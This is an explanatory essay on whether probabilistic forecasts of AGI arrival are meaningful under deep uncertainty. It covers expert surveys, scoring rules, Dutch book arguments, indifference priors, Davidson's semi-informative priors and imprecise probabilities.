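# Whether Numerical Forecasts of AI Progress Mean Anything Under Deep Uncertainty

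## What an AI forecast states, and what deep uncertainty is

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Many now give a probability that a milestone will arrive by a certain date, or a year by which the forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving. The milestone that gets the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ a good deal. Surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models all produce dates for it. People dispute whether these numbers mean anything because nobody has seen such an event before and experts disagree about what would cause it.

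### Reading one forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel answered in April and May 2026. Several forecasters have since moved their own dates closer, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounted that November in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but this doesn't change how to read the figures.

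The 80% is a probability. The median year means that if AGI comes this century, it is as likely to come by 2050 as after it. 2050 is not necessarily the most likely single year, which could be much earlier if the distribution has a long tail. The middle half of the distribution runs from 2039 to 2065, so the typical expert sees even odds that the true date falls outside that 26-year window.

The condition that AGI comes at all is easy to overlook. If there is an 80% chance that AGI ever comes, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the published points. These figures are rough, because medians taken over different people's answers do not multiply exactly. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore slightly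 overstates what the experts claimed.

"Median" also has a second meaning here. The median expert is the one whose answer falls in the middle when the institute ranks all the experts' answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The window from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's uncertainty. It does not show how much the experts disagree with one another.

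### Frequency and credence

A 50% chance can mean two different things. On the frequency reading, the probability of an outcome is the share of trials in which it occurs, or more exactly the value that share approaches as the trials continue. Hoppe's *The Limits of Numerical Probability* names Richard von Mises as the principal founder of this view. It suits dice and insurance well, but, as an article in Mises Daily explains, it allows probabilities only where somebody can repeat the trial and compare each event with others of its class.

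On the other reading, a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A common way to measure a credence is to ask what price the person would think fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. A price of fifty cents corresponds to a credence of 0.5. Two people can hold different credences about the same event without either having miscounted, because there may be no cases to count.

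The years to 2050 will happen only once, so nobody can measure how often AGI arrives by then. The LEAP figure is therefore a credence, or strictly the median of many credences. Frequencies can still inform a forecast indirectly. A forecaster may choose a reference class, which is a set of past cases to compare with the new one, and count how those cases turned out. For AGI, the class might be earlier technologies that experts thought were decades away. But the forecaster must then judge that AGI belongs in that class, and that judgement is itself a matter of credence.

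### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight built a theory of profit on the difference between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. He reserved "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot measure, usually because the situation is too close to unique for anyone to form such a group.

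Knight bases this on three types of probability judgement. The first is *a priori* probability, which anyone can calculate for a die without throwing it. The second is statistical probability, which applies to fires and bursting champagne bottles. No producer knows which bottles will burst, but a steady proportion do, so the loss becomes a regular cost of making champagne. The third is the estimate, where Knight finds no valid basis of any kind for classifying cases. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer judges how the venture will turn out and how far to trust that judgement, and expresses that trust as a fraction, like a real probability. Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat that fraction as an objective chance of being right.

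An AGI date closely resembles the manufacturer's estimate. The expert gives a year and a spread around it to express confidence in that year, but has no record of previous AGIs on which to base either. Knight did not dismiss such estimates. People act on them constantly, and he held that for somebody facing a single decision on its own merits, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The line between risk and uncertainty is also blurred. Cases range gradually from near-identical insurance policies to an almost unique exercise of judgement, and with a loose enough notion of similarity, one can always form some class of similar cases.

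John Maynard Keynes drew a similar scale sixteen years later in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in the relevant sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is only moderately so. At the far end he put the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the obsolescence of a new invention, which is the example closest to AI progress. On these matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever ..." He added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had properly calculated the weighted advantages and disadvantages. Both critics and defenders of AI timelines can therefore find support in the passage.

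The current term, deep uncertainty, comes with a definition by three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute. It applies, according to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

- the right models of the forces that will shape the future;
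- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Their own response was to look for actions that do reasonably well across many futures instead of best in one.

AGI seems to meet every condition for deep uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a later RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes part of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differing definitions of it. Much of the disagreement remains even when people use the same definition and information. People with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Values differ too. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation quite differently.

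The RAND definition of deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's notion of uncertainty in a way that matters for surveys. Knight's uncertainty can affect one person making a hard decision alone, while deep uncertainty can also arise among people who are each fairly sure of their own model but cannot persuade the others. A question can therefore be deeply uncertain even if every member of an expert panel has an exact probability distribution for the answer. Each member can have a credence, but there is no agreed model or record of past cases that would oblige the others to share it.

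### Scoring a forecaster

Knight also saw that when nobody can group the events, one can still group a person's judgements, taking many decisions in all sorts of situations and counting how often that person was right. He thought people do this informally all the time when they decide whom to trust or hire. But such a record is evidence of a person's powers only "in a more or less defined field of prediction", so a superforecaster's record on elections may not show skill at predicting when AGI will arrive.

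Forecast scoring formalizes Knight's idea. Meteorologists developed much of it because they can check their forecasts against the weather every day. Two properties of forecasts matter most. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. *Discrimination* means that events that happen get higher probabilities than events that do not.

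The most common overall measure is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

A natural worry is that forecasters will shade their numbers to improve their scores. Under the Brier score they have no reason to. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is 0.7 and consider what score that person should expect from various reports:

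| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Whatever a forecaster's credence, reporting it honestly minimizes the expected squared penalty. If the credence is *p* and the report is *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The report does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule is called *proper* if the honest report minimizes the expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other report does. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting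 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.0, and would do best to feign certainty.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being very informative. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), but tells people only how often it rains overall. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09, and people know when to carry an umbrella. The whole improvement comes from discrimination, the ability to distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is not.

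Forecasts can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. A third forecaster who says 51% before every wet day and 49% before every dry one separates the two perfectly, yet scores 0.24, worse than the almanac, because the stated probabilities are far from the observed frequencies. Glahn (2004) criticized the ROC, a popular measure of discrimination in meteorology, because it does not measure calibration, so poorly calibrated forecasts may look as good as well-calibrated ones.

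Checking calibration requires many resolved forecasts. One outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was good, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Distinguishing a true frequency of 70% from one of 60% with moderate confidence takes about eighty independent questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Waiting will not solve this for AGI itself, which can arrive at most once. Any track record has to come from other questions, and someone then has to argue that skill on those questions carries over to AGI.

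### Three senses of "meaningful"

When people ask whether an AI forecast is meaningful, they may be asking whether the number has a definite meaning, whether it carries information about the world, or whether it improves anybody's decisions. The answers to these questions can differ. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) similarly distinguished a weather forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgement, its quality (how well forecasts match observations) and its value to users. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had to leave out consistency when they evaluated a set of weather forecasts under this scheme. Outsiders see what a forecaster publishes but seldom what the forecaster thinks. This is a good part of the case for proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

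An AGI forecast is harder to give a definite meaning than a rain forecast, because it also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote fairly demanding ones. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The criteria are met if more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. However, a footnote in the same post describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar. By contrast, the last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that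 this prediction comes with no definition, although the publication otherwise grades its own predictions every year.

Readers can also misread a number whose meaning is clear. An early LEAP question, quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. The two are different, as the blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, because a panellist who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute revised the report after the criticism.

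Whether a forecast carries information depends on its calibration and discrimination, and a clear forecast can carry none, as when a forecaster says 30% every day. Usefulness also depends on the decision. Suppose an agency can prepare for some AI milestone at a cost of 1, and would lose 10 if the milestone arrived and it was unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 10%. Revising the forecast from 12% to 8% would therefore reverse the agency's decision, while revising it from 20% to 60% would not change it. Murphy noted that the relation between quality and value is generally nonlinear, and that a forecast can lose value even as it improves on a single measure of quality. *Predictability past predictability present* adds that the value of a weather forecast depends on people's ability to take mitigating action as well as on its information. For AGI, that ability may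 be scarcer than the information. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official learns little from a 20% chance of an event about whether any particular course of action would change that chance.

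## Whether ignorance can be expressed as a single probability

Keynes thought that some questions have no calculable probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had taken nearly the opposite view a few years earlier. De Finetti (1933) wrote in *On the Probability Concept* that everyone makes conjectures and relies on the probability of those conjectures to judge, reason and control actions and interests. On this view, people who say they have no idea when AGI will come still have a credence about it. They choose careers and pensions, and some of those choices make sense only if AGI is likely enough, or unlikely enough, within their working lives.

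### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey independently developed this idea into a theory of probability. Ramsey (1931) argued in *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, that the odds a person will accept on a bet measure that person's degree of belief. A person who thinks a price is fair must be willing to either buy or sell the bet at that price. For example, the philosopher Alan Hajek would be as happy to sell a bet that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents as to buy it.

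Suppose somebody has a price of this kind for every statement. A bookmaker can look for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the person's own prices that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. A person with a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial will pay $1.02 for the two tickets. Exactly one will pay $1, so the person loses two cents.

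The same thing can happen less obviously with timeline forecasts. A forecaster might give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, a 30% chance of arriving from 2041 to 2060, and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2060. Each number looks sensible alone. The bookmaker sells the forecaster tickets on the two shorter periods and buys a ticket on the whole period from the forecaster.

| The forecaster's bet | AGI by 2040 | AGI in 2041–2060 | No AGI by 2060 |
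|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "by 2040" for $0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Buys "2041–2060" for $0.30 | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Sells "by 2060" for $0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The forecaster loses ten cents in every column because the chances they give the two shorter periods add up to 60%, while they give the whole period only 50%. Raising that last figure to 60% removes the loss. The bookmaker needs no opinion about AI to arrange these bets. In general, a person is exposed to a Dutch book if and only if their credences break the rules of probability. Ramsey and de Finetti concluded that a rational person's credences must obey those rules.

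Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a long debate over what he meant to prove. He gave more of his paper to preferences, setting out axioms for how a person ranks options and deriving the laws of probability from them. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the best-known theorem of this type in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It applies to a person who can rank any two courses of action, never ranks them in a circle, and, when choosing between two actions, ignores any circumstances in which both would turn out the same. Savage proved that if the person also meets a few more technical conditions, they choose as if they had exactly one probability for every event, put a value on every outcome, and always took the action with the highest expected value. Choices that meet these conditions are enough to determine the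 person's credences, so nobody has to name a price or gamble for money.

### What consistency leaves open

These arguments don't limit how wrong a person can be. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 95% chance and its absence a 5% chance is safe from Dutch books, and so is one who gives 1% and 99%. A terribly calibrated forecaster, whose 90% forecasts come true one time in ten, can also be consistent. Ramsey himself separated a "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic of how people should learn about the world.

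A person also probably doesn't need to have a single price for everything. Someone might buy a ticket on "AGI by 2050" for 20 cents or less, sell one for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. No bookmaker can build a Dutch book against those prices. The person's attitude looks more like an imprecise probability, a range instead of a number, and the betting argument gives no reason to call it irrational. Hajek initially assumes a single price for buying and selling, but says he will relax that assumption later.

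De Finetti could answer that people have to act, and that acting commits them to a single probability. But most actions commit them only to a range. Suppose an agency's costs justify preparing for an AI milestone if its probability is above 10%. The agency will prepare whether it believes the probability is 12% or 70%, so its decision doesn't show which it believes. Narrowing the range would take many more choices at other costs, including choices the agency will never face.

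Savage avoids this problem by assuming that the person can already rank every pair of actions, which is close to assuming the answer. People under deep uncertainty are likely to say that they cannot rank some actions and do not regard them as equally good either. The theorem shows that anyone with a complete and orderly ranking has precise credences, but it does not show whether reason requires a complete ranking.

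Bets on AGI are also hard to interpret as credences because AGI might change what money is worth. Suppose a person's credence in AGI by 2050 is 50%, but they expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them in a world with AGI. If all payments fall due in 2050, they would be indifferent to buying a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then at a price of 33 cents. Reading that price as their credence would understate it by 17 percentage points. Savage's theorem has a similar weakness because it requires an outcome to have the same value in all circumstances.

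### Spreading belief evenly

Someone who accepts that they ought to have a credence even when they know nothing relevant must still decide what it should be. The oldest answer is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to each possibility unless there is a reason to favour one. Bas van Fraassen's 1989 chapter *Indifference* traces the idea to a note that Leibniz wrote in 1678.

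Assuming that all possibilities are equally likely has had successes. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon asked how often a dropped needle would cross one of a set of parallel lines drawn on the floor. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every position and angle of the needle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. People have since tested this with many needle drops, and the results agree very well with Buffon's figure.

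In van Fraassen's own, less encouraging example, a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But an edge of 1 cm means a face of 1 square cm, and the largest faces are 4 square cm, so if every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. The three descriptions are logically equivalent but give contradictory answers. A person would need to know something about the factory to have a reason to prefer one of them, and the principle is meant for people who lack that knowledge.

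The same is true of waiting times for AGI. Suppose somebody knows only that AGI will take between 1 and 100 years. They could spread their belief evenly over the years. They could also spread it evenly over the logarithm of the years, so that the span from 1 to 10 years gets the same probability as the span from 10 to 100. Or they could spread it evenly over the average speed of research, which would be between 1% and 100% of the remaining distance per year.

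| Belief spread evenly over | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 9% | About 50 years |
| The logarithm of years | 50% | 10 years |
| Average speed of progress | 91% | About 2 years |

All three forecasters have the same information, and each could truthfully claim to have favoured no possibility over any other.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by looking for the symmetries of a problem. If a quantity is always positive and the unit of measurement should not matter, then probability must be spread evenly over the quantity's logarithm. This works for the cubes as long as the range of possible sizes does not extend down to zero. Van Fraassen calculates that if a cube's edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the chance that it is no longer than 2 cm is 63%, and the answer is the same using areas.

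But the method fails on a glass of wine and water. The glass holds 10 cc, with at least 1 cc of each liquid, and the question is whether at least half of the mixture is water. The logarithmic spread gives a probability of 27% when applied to the proportion of water, and 50% when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes accepted that this case remained ambiguous. Van Fraassen concluded that a probability fixed by logic alone was "a philosophical will-o'-the-wisp".

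As with the cubes, the choice of unit should not matter for AGI, whether somebody counts in months or years. But the logarithmic spread also needs a natural zero point, and AGI has at least two. Counting from today, the logarithmic spread gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting from 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, the total time to AGI is between 71 and 170 years, and the chance for the same ten years is only 14%. The results also depend on the limits. If the longest possible wait is 1,000 years instead of 100, the 50% falls to 33%, and the 9% from an even spread over years falls to 0.9%.

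Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, draws the stronger conclusion that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He argues that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in any outcome that might or might not happen as in each of its parts. They would believe equally in "AGI in the 2030s", "AGI in the 2040s" and "AGI in one of those two decades". But the probability of AGI in one of the two decades must be the sum of the probabilities for each, so all three can be equal only if they are zero.

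This seems right about complete ignorance, but hardly anyone is completely ignorant about AGI. People know that ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year, and that AI researchers have been trying since the 1950s. The more practical question is how much such limited knowledge can help a forecaster.

### Forecasting AGI from almost no knowledge

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. His *rule of succession* gives (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same each day but unknown, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. If *N* attempts at something have all failed, the same rule gives the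 next attempt a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Researchers had failed to build AGI in the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance over the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

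Davidson did not believe this figure. The same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answers also depend on how long a trial lasts. With one trial every two years instead of every year, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one trial a month it rises to 99%. This is the same difficulty as with the cubes, since people can divide ten years into trials in different ways, just as they can measure a cube in different ways.

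His repair was to keep the general method but choose the starting point using ordinary knowledge about technology. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how many people and how much computing power AI research was using, and that AGI had not arrived. What should that person believe in 2021? The answer depends on four inputs:

- the *first-trial probability*, the chance of AGI that one would have given the first year of research;
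- the *virtual successes*, imaginary successes like Laplace's, which control how quickly failures lower the estimate;
- the date from which to count failures;
- what counts as one trial, such as a calendar year.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson's central estimate for *N* was 300, and he usually took *v* to be 1. With these values, the chance is 1/300 in the first year and 1/364 after 64 failures. Over the following sixteen years, this gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

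The forecast now depends almost entirely on the 1/300, which Davidson chose by drawing on four reference classes. The table shows the value each class suggests and the chance of AGI by 2036 that his formula then gives, counting yearly trials from 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
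| High-impact technology that a scientific field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more aggressively below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

The widest range is in the top row, the class that Davidson thought most informative. He listed eleven scientific and technological achievements in it, with a median completion time of 75 years. But a list of achievements leaves out the fields that failed, and how much to correct for that is subjective. He had the best data for mathematical conjectures, the class he thought least relevant. The class of transformative developments has very few members, possibly none with an impact comparable to AGI's. He called all these arguments fairly weak and said that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by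 a factor of three in either direction, or perhaps more.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate for the period to 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have ever put in, and to 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system. More trials fit into the period under these definitions because the number of AI researchers and the computing power of the largest systems were both growing fast. The starting date matters mainly when the first-trial probability is high. With a probability of 1/100, counting yearly trials from 2000 gives 12% by 2036 and counting from 1956 gives 8.9%. With 1/1000, both dates give 1.5%.

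Davidson combined the models to get an overall figure. In the central case, he put an initial weight of 30% on each definition of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Cautious choices gave 1% and 5%, and aggressive ones gave 18% and 35%. He acknowledged that he chose the initial weights by intuition.

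Research may not resemble a lottery with the same odds every year, so Davidson also simulated projects that need several steps in sequence. These models gave a much lower chance of success in the early years than the lottery model did. After about fifty years, however, the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, if both gave the same chance of success in the first century. They agreed because the simulated forecaster does not know how many steps remain, and there might be only one. The shape of the model therefore seems to matter less than the judgements that go into it, at least for the few alternatives he tried.

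### Whether arbitrary starting points wash out

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Their standard reply to complaints about arbitrary starting points is that people can start almost anywhere, because enough shared evidence will bring their estimates together. Davidson gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country who has seen ten dry days in a row. If the traveller's estimate of the daily chance of rain began at 1/2, it is now 1/12. If it began at 1/50, it is now 1/60. The two estimates differed by a factor of 25 at first and now differ by a factor of five. If two such travellers stayed for 1,000 days and saw rain on 300 of them, their starting estimates would hardly matter, because the same method would put the chance of rain at 30.0% for one and 28.7% for the other.

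There is no such run of mixed results for AGI, because every year so far has been a failure and the first success will end the series. Davidson thought first-trial probabilities from 1/50 to 1/3000 were defensible. The ends of that range are 60 times apart. After 64 years without AGI they become 1/114 and 1/3064, which are still 27 times apart. The two forecasts would come within a factor of two of each other only after 2,900 years of failure. For his narrower preferred range, from 1/100 to 1/1000, it would take 800 years.

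After 64 years without AGI, the differences between some starting probabilities barely matter. A forecaster who began at 1/2 would have been at 1/66 in 2020, and one who began at 1/10 would have been at 1/74, which is practically the same. But this evidence mainly changes the forecasts of people who expected AGI to be easy. Somebody who expected it to take a thousand years has learned almost nothing from the first 64. Davidson similarly argued that past failure is a good reason to doubt very short timelines, but that a chance much below 5% by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

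His virtual successes also show that a single probability leaves out how firmly a forecaster holds it. Suppose three forecasters all begin with a 1/100 chance of AGI per year, but with 0.1, 1 and 10 virtual successes. After a century without AGI, their estimates are 1/1100, 1/200 and 1/110. A forecaster can convey some of this ignorance by giving a distribution over possible chances, as Davidson did, although somebody then has to choose the distribution.

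A Bayesian might fairly object that all this ignores most of the evidence. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, so his method treats the years since 2020 only as further failures to develop AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years were left. That assumption has held, but several forecasters moved their dates closer over the same period because they saw the systems improve. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to revise using such evidence.

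Revising it takes another judgement, however. A forecaster must decide how much more likely the recent progress would be if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it does not. Suppose two people start from 4.6% and see the same progress. One thinks that progress is twenty times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036, and moves to 49%. The other thinks it is only twice as likely, since AI could advance this far and then stall, and moves to 9%. To settle which ratio is right, they would need to know what AI looked like ten years before AGI arrived, preferably in several cases, and there has not yet been one.

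## Ranges, degrees of support and possibilities nobody has thought of

A forecaster who cannot choose between 9% and 49% might report the whole range. Another might give a single number and say how much evidence supports it. Both ideas appear in Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), published sixteen years before he wrote about wars and copper prices. Keynes argued in the book that some arguments have probabilities nobody can put a number on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

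### Weight of evidence

New evidence can raise or lower a probability. Keynes noticed that either way it gives people "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion", and he called this an increase in the *weight* of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with two coins. Somebody knows that one coin is fair and has watched it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other coin may be biased either way, and nobody has tossed it yet. A 50% chance of heads is a natural estimate for both coins, but only the first estimate rests on much evidence.

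Someone who assigns a single probability to each event can still express this difference. Under Laplace's rule, seeing one more head moves the untested coin from 50% to 67% and the tested coin from 50% to 50.5%. A forecaster could also say how far a particular piece of news would move their AGI date, which would tell readers a good deal about how much evidence supports it. But this doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the tested coin, since two bets at 50% are worth the same to a person who cares only about expected winnings.

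### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, used that preference to challenge the whole theory. In his example, an urn holds 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| On blue | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $67 |
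| On "not red" | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |
| On "not blue" | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 to $100 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on blue, and also prefer "not red" to "not blue". Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know. They can't be maximizing expected winnings with a single set of probabilities, because preferring red would then mean that they think red more likely than blue, and preferring "not red" would mean the opposite.

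Experimenters have found this pattern repeatedly, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some later experiments in which it was rarer than people usually suppose. A more mundane possible explanation is that people suspect the unknown proportion has been rigged against them, because in ordinary life somebody who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it.

The preference can also cost money. Bets on blue and on "not blue" together pay $100 whatever happens, and so do bets on red and on "not red". Suppose somebody holds the first pair and pays $1 to swap blue for red, then another $1 to swap "not blue" for "not red". They have spent $2 and are still certain to receive $100, just as they were before. They would see this if they considered the two swaps together, but it is an open question whether a reasonable person has to do that.

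### Sets of probabilities

The theory of imprecise probability represents a person's beliefs about the urn by a set of probability distributions instead of one. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, and together they cover every way of dividing the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. The probability of blue therefore ranges from 0 to 2/3, as does the probability of yellow. The set also shows that these two probabilities always add up to 2/3, which the ranges alone do not.

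The statistician Peter Walley developed this theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In his betting interpretation, the ends of the range are a person's highest buying price and lowest selling price for a bet. Walley thought lack of information was the most important reason for a range. The philosopher James Joyce describes the set as a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything and revises it in the usual Bayesian way. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and suspends judgement where they disagree. Joyce thinks even a perfect reasoner, with unlimited powers of calculation, should have a range when the evidence is unspecific.

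The person who knew only that AGI would take between 1 and 100 years got a 9%, 50% or 91% chance of AGI within ten years, depending on how they spread their belief. A committee would let them keep all three answers and say that the chance is somewhere from 9% to 91%. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it reflects how little they know.

Suspending judgement also differs from thinking that two options are equally good. Someone who is indifferent between two bets should prefer one of them once a dollar is added to its prize. Someone who is undecided because the committee is split will probably stay undecided after the extra dollar. Similarly, a small piece of news about AI can leave a forecaster as undecided as before about whether AGI is more likely than not by 2050, even though every member of the committee has taken the news into account.

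But a range can be so wide that a forecaster never learns anything from evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts with a range of 1% to 50% for AGI by some date, and then sees progress that is twenty times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The range moves up to between 17% and 95%. A range of 0% to 100% would stay the same after any amount of such evidence. Walley accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance and pointed out that people who start with nearly complete ignorance can still learn. A forecaster who starts at 0.1% to 99.9% and sees three independent pieces of evidence of that strength ends up with a range entirely above 88%. But to learn at all, a forecaster must first rule out the extremes, and needs some reason to do so.

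### Passing up a sure gain

The best-known objection to ranges is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010). Suppose somebody's probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. They will be offered a bet against rain and, immediately afterwards, a bet on rain. They know this in advance, care only about money and will learn nothing about the weather between the two bets.

| Bet | Rain | No rain | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
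|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against rain | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5.00 |
| On rain | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10.00 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |

Anyone with a single probability takes at least one of the bets, because the bet against rain is attractive below 60% and the bet on rain is attractive above 40%. For the person with the range, each bet looks good to some of the committee and bad to others, so it seems permissible to refuse one and then the other. But refusing both brings nothing, while accepting both would have brought a certain $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

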